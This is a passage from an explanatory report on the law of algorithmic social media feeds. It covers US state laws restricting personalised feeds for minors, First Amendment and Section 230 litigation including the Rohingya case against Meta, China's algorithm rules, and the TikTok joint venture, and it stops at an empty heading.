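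Other exceptions cover direct messages and the next item in a creator's existing series, if it doesn't play automatically. SB 976 also leaves out sites where users interact only to trade or to review products, which deals with the problem British ministers had with Amazon and eBay. The definition covers only media that users generate or share, so it also excludes Netflix's licensed films.

Both states justify their laws mainly by pointing to the time children spend online. In the 2020 experiment by Guess and colleagues, chronological feeds cut the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram, but some of that time moved to rival apps. A state law would change all covered services at once, so teenagers would have fewer places to find a similar feed.

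### New York's final rules and California's second law

New York's law had little practical effect until the state explained how companies should check ages. Hughes (2026) reported the final rules on 28 July 2026 in *New NYS law aims to block kids from personalized social media feeds*. From 25 January 2027, a covered service must establish that a user is at least 18, or get a parent's consent, before supplying a restricted feed. It must offer a way to prove age without a government ID, and the rules limit how it can use the information it collects.

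The restriction also burdens adults, because a service can't tell which users are children without checking everybody. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and X, made this one of its main objections when it sued New York on 23 November. In an earlier response, *New York's Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime*, NetChoice complained that the state didn't need to "replace parents". That objection is odd, because any parent can lift the restriction.

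A newer California law bans personalised feeds and autoplay for under-16s. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026 as part of a package of 13 bills. *California has banned personalised feeds for under-16s* (Stanciuc, 2026) contrasts the ban, which makes the choice for that age group, with the EU's off switch and Australia's proposed one, which work only if people use them.

The drawback is that a 15-year-old who wants a feed of chess puzzles has to search for them or follow accounts that post them. SB 976's consent rule would still affect 16- and 17-year-olds.

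### Moody v. NetChoice

Whether these laws survive depends largely on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about Florida and Texas laws that limited large platforms' power to remove or demote posts. NetChoice challenged both laws under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The Supreme Court sent the cases back to the lower courts because those courts had not properly examined everything the laws covered.

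Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, nevertheless largely sided with the platforms. She treated a platform that compiles other people's posts, and leaves out messages it dislikes, as a speaker. The main precedent was a 1974 ruling that Florida could not force a newspaper to print replies from political candidates it had criticised. Kagan reasoned that the choices made in Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage are editorial because they apply the companies' written standards about what they don't want to promote.

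In a footnote, the majority said it was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", without regard to independent content standards. The ruling therefore left open whether such feeds are protected.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised the same doubt in a separate opinion, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials*. In her view, if people decide to remove posts that promote a candidate and write software to find them, the First Amendment protects that decision even if the software does most of the deleting. She thought the answer might be different for software that shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. She also asked about a company that tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leaves the tool to determine which posts qualify.

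Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, went further. He thought that arranging posts in chronological order expresses nothing, and he questioned whether an AI system's decision is as expressive as a person's when the system's own programmers can't explain it.

### The first California case

NetChoice sued California in November 2024, four months after *Moody*. Its *Complaint* (2024) likened personalised feeds to the work of editors, cable operators and parade organisers. Judge Davila blocked the limits on notifications and a requirement to publish the number of minors using each service, but left the feed rules in place.

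NetChoice brought a facial challenge, which asks a court to strike down a law for everyone. To win, it had to show that the law's unconstitutional uses substantially outweighed its constitutional ones. Davila found that NetChoice had not shown most or all of the feeds covered by SB 976 to be expressive. NetChoice also argued on behalf of particular members, but Davila held that each company would have to take part and explain how its feed worked.

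On 9 September 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed. Nelson (2025) wrote in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* that an algorithm that carries out human editors' directions is likely to be expressive, while one that only gives users what they appear to want probably isn't. A court has to examine the particular algorithm to decide where it falls between the two.

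The appeals court struck down a rule that required services to hide like counts from minors by default. A service could show a post but not tell the child how many people had liked it, so the rule restricted a specific statement. Courts uphold such rules only if no less restrictive measure would work, and California could have encouraged voluntary filters instead. But the court upheld the rule that minors' accounts be private by default, because it applied regardless of what the child posted. This suggests that a feed law might survive even if feeds are speech, because a rule about which data a service uses looks more like the privacy setting than the rule on like counts.

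The *Harvard Law Review* case note *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* called the appeals court's reasoning inconsistent. The ruling left the central question undecided but told companies how to get an answer, and in November 2025 Meta, Google and TikTok brought their own cases. Meta's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) says the company sued because the Ninth Circuit had required its individual participation.

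### Does a prediction carry a message?

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, supported California. Its *Brief of Electronic Privacy Information Center and Law & Technology Scholars* (2026) argued that the systems behind these feeds evaluate users rather than messages. According to EPIC, the software doesn't take into account what a video means or how it changes the meaning of the videos around it, so the resulting feed can't be a statement by the company.

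Davila largely accepted this on 5 August 2026 and refused to block the law. The companies had described their message as, roughly, "we think you will find this interesting". Davila replied that they had left the decision about what was interesting to a calculation, and that the result was "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

The companies answered that people design the systems and choose their goals. California's lawyers compared this to a company telling a user that it thinks "blank" is interesting, without filling in the blank. When a company bans nudity, it does fill in the blank, with a moral judgment that applies to all users. Davila added that a recommender may promote material that the company's own standards condemn, such as posts encouraging self-harm.

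A mirror is a poor description of how ranking works. In the earlier example, changing a weight reversed the order of the photograph and the argument, even though the user was the same. The company chose the weight, not the user. But a weight on replies favours no particular opinion, so it is hard to say what message the choice conveys.

In *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, Calvert (2026) argues against the idea that speech must carry a moral judgment to deserve protection. This is a good objection, since a magazine editor who picks stories only because readers will enjoy them is still editing. Calvert also points out that children have a right to receive lawful speech, and that the law makes it harder for them to find the videos they want.

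In September 2026 the dean of UC Berkeley's law school and other professors sided with the companies in the appeal. They argued that the First Amendment protects judgments about "whether individual messages fit together in a specific compilation", according to MediaPost's *Watchdogs, Experts* (2026). Lawyers on this side also worry that the test would have judges decide which ways of delivering content are "expressive enough", and that the judges' own views would influence the answer, according to Baughman's *Is an algorithmic feed 'speech'?* (2026).

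Zhao, in *TikTok After Moody*, replies to two academic versions of the companies' argument. The legal scholar Jack Balkin holds that maximising engagement is a human goal, so the feed expresses it. Zhao answers that if "this is relevant to you" counts as a message, then even a chronological feed is protected, because its designer could claim to have chosen recent posts for their relevance. Another scholar, Stuart Benjamin, notes that the Supreme Court protected cable companies' choices of channels even though those choices were based partly on guesses about what customers wanted. Zhao responds that a person choosing channels inevitably judges their subject and quality, whereas software can work from viewing records alone.

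Zhao's reply to Benjamin is stronger against a system that actually ignores content, but whether any large service runs such a system is a question of fact.

### Does any feed respond "solely" to behaviour?

Probably none of the large feeds, taken as a whole, responds only to how users behave. X's safety checks, Facebook's demotion of posts rated false and TikTok's dispersion software all depend on what a post contains. Davila wrote that the companies' algorithms find what is interesting "divorced from any understanding of the underlying content". That is hard to reconcile with dispersion, though it may describe the model that predicts viewing. The legal scholars Evelyn Douek and Genevieve Lakier, whom Zhao cites, think the class of feeds described in the footnote is "probably close to nil".

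Davila answered by dividing the system into stages. A company first removes or demotes material that breaks its standards, then ranks what is left for each user. SB 976 affects only this ranking, so the company's right to moderate is intact.

The stages are less separate than this implies, because a demotion changes the score that the prediction produces. Suppose a service halves the score of videos that nearly break its rules. The middle column gives one teenager's predicted interest, and the last column gives the average viewer's, which the service could use without profiling anyone.

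| | Score for this teenager | Score for the average viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline video | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Ordinary video | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The ordinary video ranks higher in both columns only because the borderline one is penalised. The teenager's feed therefore depends on a content standard and not "solely" on behaviour. The company can still obey SB 976 without changing the penalty, because the law removes only the personal prediction.

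This suggests a sounder defence of the law than the claim that feeds express nothing. A court could accept that a feed is partly the company's speech and still find that a limit on personal data barely affects the expressive part. The companies' best reply is that a feed is a single product whose value lies in matching their standards to each viewer. MediaPost's *Social Platforms Make New Push To Block Law Restricting Recommendations* (2026) reported that Meta told the court the restrictions would make Facebook and Instagram "unrecognizable".

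SB 976 is also broader than the footnote in *Moody*. The law covers feeds that use personal data "in whole or in part", while the footnote left open only the question of feeds that respond "solely" to behaviour. A feed assembled by editors and then lightly sorted for each user would fall under the law but probably outside the footnote.

If expressiveness decides the outcome, companies also have a reason to add editorial rules. A feed that promoted compassionate posts, as some feeds did in the experiment by Stray, Baker and colleagues, would have a stronger claim to protection than one that only maximised viewing time. That incentive may be healthy, but a company could also add a token rule just to strengthen its legal case.

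### State courts and the appeals

Judges in several state courts have also relied on the footnote. Fourteen attorneys general sued TikTok in October 2024 under consumer protection and similar laws, and Zhao counts at least ten whose cases have survived TikTok's attempts to have them dismissed. The New York judge reasoned that the state was complaining about the user's editorial choices, not TikTok's. Illinois alleges that TikTok ranks videos by who watched, liked and shared them, and ignores the features of the videos themselves.

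These rulings establish less than their number suggests. At this stage a judge assumes the state's account is true, so nobody has yet tested the claims about what information TikTok's software uses. Evidence about dispersion could weaken Illinois's claim at trial. Some judges avoided the issue by treating features such as endless scrolling as harmful regardless of what the videos contain. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for defective product design. The judge later rejected their defence under Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for users' posts.

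In California, Davila refused on 21 August to suspend the feed rules during the companies' appeal. MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) quotes the finding that the companies had not shown that complying in the meantime would cause them irreparable harm. On 10 September they asked the Ninth Circuit to block the law, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026). The appeal is pending. SB 976 applies only to users whom a company actually knows to be minors until age checks begin in January, which will make the outcome of the appeal more urgent.

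The federal court hearing the New York case may reach a different answer, since it is in another circuit and isn't bound by the Ninth Circuit's decisions. If appeals courts disagree, the Supreme Court is more likely to take up the question it left open in *Moody*.

Congress has considered similar rules. The Kids Off Social Media Act would stop platforms from using personal data to recommend posts to anyone under 17, and the Senate Commerce Committee approved it in February 2025. The Kids Online Safety Act would require platforms to let minors opt out of personalised recommendations. The Senate passed a version by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the full House never voted on it, and its sponsors reintroduced it in May 2025. Neither bill had become law by the end of 2025.

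## The Rohingya case against Facebook

In the United States, the First Amendment limits the laws that states can pass about feeds, and Section 230 limits lawsuits by people who believe a feed harmed them. Section 230's reach depends partly on whether recommending a post is part of publishing it or a separate act.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 forbids courts to treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. The victim of a libellous post can sue its author, but generally not the site that carried it.

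On 28 April 2026 the Ninth Circuit applied this rule and ruled against Rohingya refugees who had sued Meta over violence in Myanmar. All three judges said their court had interpreted Section 230 too broadly, but they disagreed about how far its protection should extend.

### What the refugees alleged

The Rohingya are a largely Muslim minority from western Myanmar. Military operations in 2017 drove more than 700,000 of them into Bangladesh. In November 2026 the International Court of Justice found, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide.

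*The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar's Genocide. What About Facebook?* (Solomon, 2026) reports that the International Court of Justice examined 43 Facebook pages that the military ran or had links to. The commander-in-chief's office alone had about 2.9 million followers. The judges treated the military's Facebook campaign as part of the evidence that Myanmar intended genocide, but they rejected a separate claim that the posts amounted to direct incitement. The court can rule only on states, so it made no finding about Meta.

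Two Rohingya women sued Meta in California in 2021 on behalf of a proposed class of refugees, seeking at least $150 billion. They alleged that Meta had arranged for phones sold in Myanmar to come with Facebook installed, had too few competent moderators, and let people post in Burmese but report posts only in English. They also blamed a ranking system that Facebook introduced in 2009, which favoured posts that drew more reactions.

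The Ninth Circuit illustrated the allegation with two posts by one user, a recipe for a Rohingya fish curry and a post spreading false claims about Rohingya plots against Buddhists. Angry readers comment on and share the false claims, so Facebook shows that post to more people, who react in turn. The user notices which post got attention and writes more like it.

In a hypothetical example, Facebook shows each post to 100 people, and then to 12 more for every reaction. If 2% of viewers react to the recipe, its audience shrinks from 100 to 24 to about 6, and roughly 130 people ever see it. If 10% react to the false claims, the audience grows by a fifth each round, and after ten more rounds over 3,200 people have seen them. Facebook applies the same rule to both posts, so the false claims can spread further without anyone at the company preferring them.

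No court has tested this account. The case ended before either side had to produce evidence, so the judges assumed that the allegations were true. Ranking may well have spread hatred further, but a page with 2.9 million followers would also have reached a large audience through a chronological feed. Measuring what the ranking added would require Facebook's own records and a baseline for comparison. The later experiments on American users found that feeds change what people see much more than their attitudes, but none took place in a country whose army was running such a campaign.

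### Why the court called it publishing

The trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had dismissed the case because the refugees missed a two-year deadline. The Ninth Circuit didn't rule on the deadline and relied on Section 230 instead. Writing for the court in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms*, Nelson (2026) explained that the law protects a company only if it runs an interactive online service, the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and the information comes from somebody else. Everyone agreed that Facebook met the first condition.

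The Ninth Circuit decides whether a claim treats a company as a publisher by asking what the company would have had to do to avoid the lawsuit. If the answer is to review, edit or remove other people's posts, the claim treats the company as a publisher. The refugees said their complaint was about design, because they faulted Meta for building a system that boosted incitement.

Two earlier Ninth Circuit rulings weighed against the Rohingya plaintiffs. In *Dyroff* (2019), the court held that the website Experience Project acted as a publisher when it recommended groups to users and sent them notifications. In 2025, the court applied the same reasoning to Grindr, a dating app that had matched a minor with adult men nearby. The judges in the Rohingya case therefore concluded that "matching users with content is publishing conduct", even when the user hasn't asked for it.

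The refugees could still have won by showing that Meta helped to create the posts or contributed to what made them unlawful. The court found that Facebook had only given people something like a blank box to type in. The complaint did not plausibly allege that the ranking system treated anti-Rohingya posts differently from any others. The rule in the numerical example is neutral in the same sense, although a company that monitored its results for a month would know what kind of post it favoured.

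The refugees also asked the court to apply Myanmar law, which has no equivalent of Section 230. The judges replied that Myanmar had no case or statute on when a social media company is liable for its users' posts, so there was too little law to apply.

The complaint about English-only reporting tools might have survived. The Ninth Circuit had ruled in 2025 that Section 230 does not always bar claims over poor reporting tools, because a company can improve them without monitoring posts. But the refugees' lawyers mentioned the complaint only once in their opening brief and did not defend it in their reply, so the judges treated it as abandoned.

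Six months later, a woman suing over sex trafficking on Instagram did better with the same argument in the Ninth Circuit's *Doe v. Facebook, Inc.* (2026). The judges let her claim about reporting tools proceed but rejected her claim that Instagram's algorithms had connected traffickers with vulnerable users.

### Force, Gonzalez and Anderson

Judges began to question this approach before the Rohingya case. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of Hamas attacks and their relatives accused Facebook of helping Hamas find supporters. The federal appeals court in New York held that Section 230 protected the company. Judge Robert Katzmann dissented in part, arguing that Facebook created new social connections when it suggested friends, groups and events, and that this went beyond publishing what somebody else had written.

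Judge Marsha Berzon of the Ninth Circuit adopted Katzmann's view two years later in *Gonzalez v. Google*. The family of a student killed by Islamic State gunmen in Paris alleged that YouTube had recommended the group's videos. Berzon felt bound by *Dyroff* and voted for Google on the point, but she urged her court to reconsider that precedent. The Ninth Circuit (2022) declined to rehear the case. The Supreme Court took the case and in 2023 sent it back without deciding whether Section 230 covers recommendations.

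In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia used a new argument to deny a platform immunity under Section 230. TikTok had recommended videos of a dangerous choking challenge to a ten-year-old girl, who died attempting it. The court relied on *Moody*, a Supreme Court decision from weeks earlier that treated some curated feeds as a platform's own expression. It reasoned that if TikTok's feed is TikTok's expression, a lawsuit over the feed is not about information that somebody else provided, and Section 230 doesn't apply.

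*Anderson* puts platforms in an awkward position. They argue against California's feed law that feeds are their own speech, but in damages cases they rely on protection from liability for other people's speech. Keller compares a feed to an anthology of other people's essays, which shows that the two positions can be consistent but also raises the question of whether the harm came from an essay or from the selection. Nelson admits that neither his court nor the Supreme Court has worked out how the two protections fit together.

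The argument could also create a perverse incentive. *Moody* left open whether a feed that responds only to users' behaviour is expressive. If it isn't, a service might keep its Section 230 protection if it simply maximised viewing time, but would lose it if it promoted thoughtful posts. The First Amendment cases give companies the opposite incentive, because editorial standards strengthen their position there.

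### Berzon's line and Nelson's

Berzon and Nelson both wrote separately in the Rohingya case, and each would draw a different boundary around recommendation.

Berzon argued that a publisher decides whether to publish, withdraw or alter something, while a service that promotes posts or connects users acts more like a "direct marketer, matchmaker, or recruiter". In her view, every recommendation carries a message from the service itself, whether an employee chose it by hand or software picked it for its popularity or tailored it to one person. She would have held that Section 230 did not bar the refugees' claims if precedent had allowed it. Judge William Fletcher joined her opinion.

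Nelson agrees that the Ninth Circuit has protected algorithms too readily, but he thinks algorithms tailored to an individual's habits and tastes are "more clearly outside" traditional publishing than generic ones. He considers Facebook's 2009 system too primitive to be a good test. He would rather the full court waited for a case about a personalised system, or about a platform that boosts posts because of its own values, and suggests TikTok may fit both descriptions.

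The judges even disagree about whether Facebook's old system was personalised. Nelson describes it as the same for everybody, but Berzon points out that, according to the complaint, it also recommended content based on users' earlier interests and connected people who had similar interests.

The table shows whether Section 230 would protect a service under each approach. "Unclear" means that the reasoning doesn't settle the matter.

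| | Ninth Circuit precedent | *Anderson* | Berzon | Nelson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Engagement-based ranking, same for everyone | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear |
| Personalised recommendations of posts | Yes | No | No | No |
| Suggestions of friends and groups | Yes | Unclear | No | Probably not |

Nelson's boundary resembles the one in California's SB 976, since both depend on profiling. It makes some historical sense, because a newspaper editor chose one front page for all readers. But it fits the Rohingya allegations badly. In the court's illustration, false claims spread because they attract reactions in general. The system needs no information about any particular reader, so a company could stop profiling and the cycle could continue.

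Berzon's boundary would exclude that cycle from Section 230's protection, but its limits are unclear because any order puts some posts ahead of others. If a chronological feed or a list of search results also counts as a recommendation, Section 230 would protect little more than storage. If they don't count, judges would need a neutral ordering to compare feeds with, and researchers who measure amplification have struggled to find one.

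Another of Nelson's proposals needs no special category for ranking. Before 1996, American law distinguished publishers from distributors such as bookshops, which were liable for a libel only if they knew or had reason to know about it. Nelson thinks Section 230 should be read with that distinction in mind. Refugees might then try to prove that Meta knew what its service was spreading. According to Solomon, Amnesty International found that Facebook had ignored repeated warnings about Myanmar. The drawback, which Keller identified, is that a company facing liability once warned has a strong reason to suppress anything people complain about.

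### The case for curation as publishing

Eric Goldman, a law professor who follows Section 230 closely, thinks both judges misunderstand publishing. In *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, he argues that choosing what to print already promotes one item over all the others, and that book publishers also advertise their books. In his view, a law that protected publishing but not recommending would cover only file-storage services such as Dropbox. Clay Calvert's defence of feeds against the California law supports Goldman's argument.

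Goldman is persuasive about posts. Putting a letter on the front page is part of publishing it, and a feed makes the same kind of decision many times over. Suggestions of people are harder to fit into his account. Newspapers printed personal advertisements, but they did not introduce two readers to each other because both had written angry letters. Goldman replies that services connect people so that they can exchange content, but telephone companies do that too. Katzmann's objection was strongest here, and it would support a narrower exception than Berzon's, covering suggested friends and groups but not the ordering of posts.

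Goldman also complains that the judges had no need to discuss Section 230. Even if a larger panel sided with the refugees on Section 230, their case would still fail unless a court also overturned the ruling on the deadline. That makes it a poor case for changing the law, as do Nelson's doubts about the age of the algorithm.

In May 2026, the refugees asked for a rehearing before 11 judges, according to MediaPost's *Court Urged To Reconsider Meta Liability Over Recommendations*. Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* reported that Meta opposed the request. On 3 November, the Ninth Circuit still cited the April ruling and rejected an argument that *Moody* had overruled *Dyroff*.

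### Suing over the design

Other plaintiffs avoid the question of recommendation by suing over features that could do harm regardless of what people post. They follow *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a case about a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. The Ninth Circuit let the claim proceed because the alleged harm, reckless driving, didn't depend on what other users posted. The Rohingya refugees could not use this precedent because their injuries came from what posts encouraged people to do.

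If every post on a service were a recipe, a teenager could still lose sleep watching videos until 3 a.m., but no post would incite a mob to attack a village. Claims about compulsive use stand a better chance than claims about incitement because compulsive use can cause harm whatever the posts say.

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury accepted such a claim from a young woman over harm to her mental health, and found against Meta and YouTube. Meta asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that she was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms themselves, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. The judge refused. Meta has a point, since people wouldn't scroll for hours without content to look at, and posts about body image may do harm through their content as well as their number. But the posts would have been there without autoplay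 or endless scrolling, and a jury can consider what those features added.

Ranking is the hardest feature to fit into this kind of lawsuit because a ranking system only decides which video comes next, whereas autoplay works the same way on every video. Goldman thinks the Rohingya ruling casts doubt on the decisions that let addiction cases proceed. At least in the Ninth Circuit, a claim that depends on recommendations looks weaker than one about endless scrolling.

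On 10 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit dismissed appeals by Meta and TikTok without deciding how far Section 230 reaches. The companies had appealed against rulings by Gonzalez Rogers, who also oversees the federal addiction cases, that the law did not block all the claims. According to MLex's *Ninth Circuit says Section 230 can't provide Meta, TikTok immunity* (2026), the judges held that Section 230 "merely provides a defense to liability—not immunity from suit". As EPIC explains, American courts prefer a single appeal after the final judgment, and the judges refused to make an exception. Stanciuc (2026), in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*, put the number of suits that could proceed at 2,400.

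The ruling could hurt smaller services more than Meta. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Cope (2026) warns in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that companies will have to fight long, expensive cases before Section 230 protects them. Meta can afford years of litigation, but a volunteer-run forum might delete a lawful post or settle a weak claim to avoid the expense.

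The design argument does not work for every plaintiff suing the platforms, either. In November 2026, a California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims over children's mental health, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

State supreme courts have been more receptive when the plaintiff is a state. In April 2026 the highest courts of Massachusetts and Nevada each allowed a state's lawsuit against Meta to continue. Nevada objects to endless scrolling, autoplay, disappearing posts, visible like counts and notifications. Its supreme court reasoned that Section 230 blocks only claims about the content of posts and that these features are not expressive enough for the First Amendment to protect.

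Meta's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asks the US Supreme Court to overturn the Nevada ruling, argues that this reasoning is contradictory. It denies features the protection of Section 230 because they are the company's own choices, then denies them the protection of the First Amendment because they are merely choices. But a feature can be a company's own work without expressing an opinion, as Snapchat's speed filter was. Meta's better argument is that editors have always decided how much to print, how long a story runs and which readers to aim it at, so a law that protects publishing ought to cover those decisions too.

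By Meta's count, appeals courts and state supreme courts have split eight to four in its favour on Section 230. The Supreme Court has declined to hear such cases before, including one in 2025 from a survivor of a church shooting who claimed that Facebook had made the gunman's views more extreme, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Rejects Bid to Sue Meta Over Church Shooting*. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson gave Meta until 10 August 2026 to seek review of the Massachusetts ruling as well, according to the Supreme Court's *Meta Platforms, Inc., et al., Applicants v. Massachusetts* (2026).

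The Nevada petition raises both Section 230 and the First Amendment. If the justices decided that Section 230 covers how a service presents posts, most of the design lawsuits would fail without a ruling on whether a feed is speech. Congress could then reopen them by amending the statute, which it could not do if the justices relied on the First Amendment.

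## China's algorithm rules and the sale of TikTok

While American courts are still deciding whether a feed is a company's own speech, the Chinese government tells companies what their feeds should promote. Its main rules, the algorithmic recommendation provisions, took effect on 1 March 2022. China also restricts the export of ranking technology, which limited what ByteDance could hand over when the United States ordered it to sell TikTok's American business.

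### Five types of algorithm

The provisions apply to services in mainland China that use "algorithmic recommendation technology" to provide information to users. Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), in *Translation*, give the definition in English. It names five types of algorithm and leaves room for others:

- generating or synthesising content
- personalised recommendation
- ranking and selection
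- search and filtering
- dispatching and decision-making

The last type includes software that assigns orders to couriers, which few people would call recommendation. A program that writes an article isn't choosing among other people's items. Of the names researchers have used, "algorithmic selection" comes closest to covering all the types, since it also includes automated writing and the allocation of resources.

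A category this wide needs different duties for different uses, and the provisions include some. Companies that dispatch workers, for example, must protect the workers' pay and rest. But other duties seem to have been written for feeds, such as the duty to let users switch off recommendations. Someone who does this in a video app can still search for videos, but a chatbot that stopped generating text would be useless.

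The broad scope of China's 2022 provisions has had lasting effects. According to the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, China's later rules on generative AI and "deep synthesis" (synthetic media such as deepfakes) rely on the provisions' filing requirement. A system built for feeds is therefore now part of how China regulates AI in general.

### Duties to users

A company must offer either recommendations that aren't based on the user's individual characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. It must also let users delete the tags it uses to target them, so someone tired of fishing videos could delete the fishing tag. As in the EU, the alternative feed doesn't have to be chronological.

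The provisions forbid models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, and a separate article forbids leading minors into addiction. Neither article defines addiction. The rules apply to Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese counterpart to TikTok, but not to TikTok, which doesn't operate in mainland China. The EU took up the subject later, in its 2026 preliminary findings on TikTok's design.

Sellers may not use customers' habits to set unreasonably different prices. If a travel app charges a regular customer 500 yuan for a hotel room and a newcomer 420 because it has learned that the regular customer never compares prices, it probably breaks the rule. But the company could describe the lower price as a welcome discount. To find out which explanation was true, a regulator would need to see what data the pricing software uses.

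According to Toner and colleagues, the government added protections for elderly people and a ban on using algorithms to obstruct competitors in the final version. It dropped the draft's ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags".

The maximum fine for breaking the rules on addictive models, the option to turn recommendations off, or filing algorithms with regulators is 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), unless another law sets a different penalty. The EU, by comparison, can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Chinese regulators can also suspend a service's updates, which would hurt a news or video app far more than the fine.

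### Promoting approved content

The media scholar Jian Xu interprets the rules as aimed mainly at political control, and much in the text supports this. Companies must "uphold mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", a phrase Chinese officials use for uplifting content that suits the government. They must display such material prominently, including on home screens, in trending searches and in pop-up windows. A service that carries news needs a permit and may distribute news only from state-approved organisations.

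Another article forbids companies to manipulate trending lists or search results to influence public opinion. This is consistent with the duty to promote approved material, which also means intervening in trending lists, if the ban is aimed at private influence on opinion rather than all influence. An editor who follows the provisions by moving a patriotic story up the list may break them by doing the same for a story about a local protest.

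Xu's reading doesn't fully explain the rules, because couriers and shoppers had real complaints and the protections for them have little to do with propaganda. Enforcement has reflected both concerns. From November 2024 to February 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, ran a campaign with three other agencies against repetitive feeds, manipulated trending lists, price discrimination and harsh delivery schedules. In September 2025 the regulator took action against the lifestyle app Xiaohongshu for displaying trivial celebrity news too prominently on its trending list, although the news itself was lawful.

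That case shows how a government can regulate ranking when nothing like the First Amendment restrains it. Cobbe and Singh also wanted to limit the recommendation of some lawful material, such as health disinformation, but a government can use the same legal tool against celebrity gossip or criticism of officials.

### The filing system

The provisions require a service to register its algorithms if it has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilisation capabilities", meaning that it can shape what people think or help them to organise. The duty doesn't depend on how much harm an algorithm could do, so a small discussion forum with a ranked feed might have to register, while a delivery company whose software sets dangerous deadlines might not.

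A company has ten working days after launching a service to file:

- its name, the form of the service and the field it works in
- the type of algorithm
- a report assessing its own algorithm
- the text it proposes to make public

The regulator then has 30 working days to check that the file is complete, issue a number and publish the entry. The company must display the number in its app with a link to the published information. Because the service has already launched and the regulator checks for completeness, the filing itself is more like registration than approval. Services that have to file must also undergo a security assessment.

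The regulator published the registry's first 30 entries in August 2022, including algorithms from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The registry shows which types of algorithm each company uses and how the company describes them. The provisions don't require anyone to publish the weights, the training data or the self-assessment, so a reader learns less about how Douyin orders videos than about how X orders posts.

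The state can learn much more than the public can, because companies must keep records, let officials inspect their systems, and supply technical help and data. Compared with the layers of oversight that Mozilla proposed, the Chinese system provides strong oversight by officials, little by the public and none by independent researchers.

### Ranking as a restricted export

In August 2020, weeks after President Donald Trump first ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China expanded its list of technologies that need a government export licence to include those that use data analysis to push personalised information to users. A buyer could still have acquired TikTok's brand, offices and users, but Beijing could now prevent ByteDance from selling the ranking system with them.

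The United States then required TikTok to separate from that system to remain available in the country. The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act of April 2024 barred app stores and hosting companies from carrying TikTok starting 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance sold it. The penalty is up to $5,000 for each American user, or up to $850 billion for 170 million users.

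A sale counts only if the president determines that a "foreign adversary" no longer controls the app and that the sale rules out any operational relationship between the American business and its former Chinese affiliates. That includes "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm". The Act defines "source code" but not "content recommendation algorithm", "operation" or "cooperation", and almost every dispute about the later deal is about what those undefined terms mean.

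TikTok argued that the Act violated the First Amendment right to free speech. The federal appeals court in Washington disagreed in December 2024, saying the government had acted "solely to protect that freedom from a foreign adversary nation" (Fortune, 2024). The Supreme Court upheld the Act the following month, relying on the danger to Americans' personal data. It is therefore less certain whether fear of a manipulated feed would have been enough on its own to uphold the Act.

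Trump, back in office, extended the deadline five times, although the Act allows one extension of up to 90 days. On 22 January 2026 a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over the American service.

### Who does what

Most of the division of labour in this table comes from *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, the joint venture's announcement as published by Silver Lake, one of its investors. The ownership entry comes from Caixin Global (2025), a Chinese business news service, which reported that licensing the algorithm to the venture also complied with China's export restrictions.

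| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Own the algorithm and license it | ByteDance |
| Retrain, test and update it on American users' data | The joint venture |
| Host it | Oracle, an American cloud company |
| Review the source code | The joint venture, with Oracle's help |
| Set the rules for content moderation | The joint venture |
| Run advertising, shopping and links with the global app | The American units of the global TikTok business |

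The arrangement formally satisfies both governments because ByteDance hasn't sold the technology and Americans operate it. Fortune (2026) noted that the arrangement closely resembles a plan ByteDance had proposed years earlier.

Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX each hold 15% of the venture. ByteDance holds 19.9%, just below the 20% at which the Act treats a foreign stake as control. It is still the largest single shareholder, as the consultancy Trivium China noted in *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026). Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors hold nearly a third, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). ByteDance and those affiliates together own about half of the venture, though several affiliates belong to American firms. TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, is one of the venture's seven directors.

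### Doubts about the safeguards

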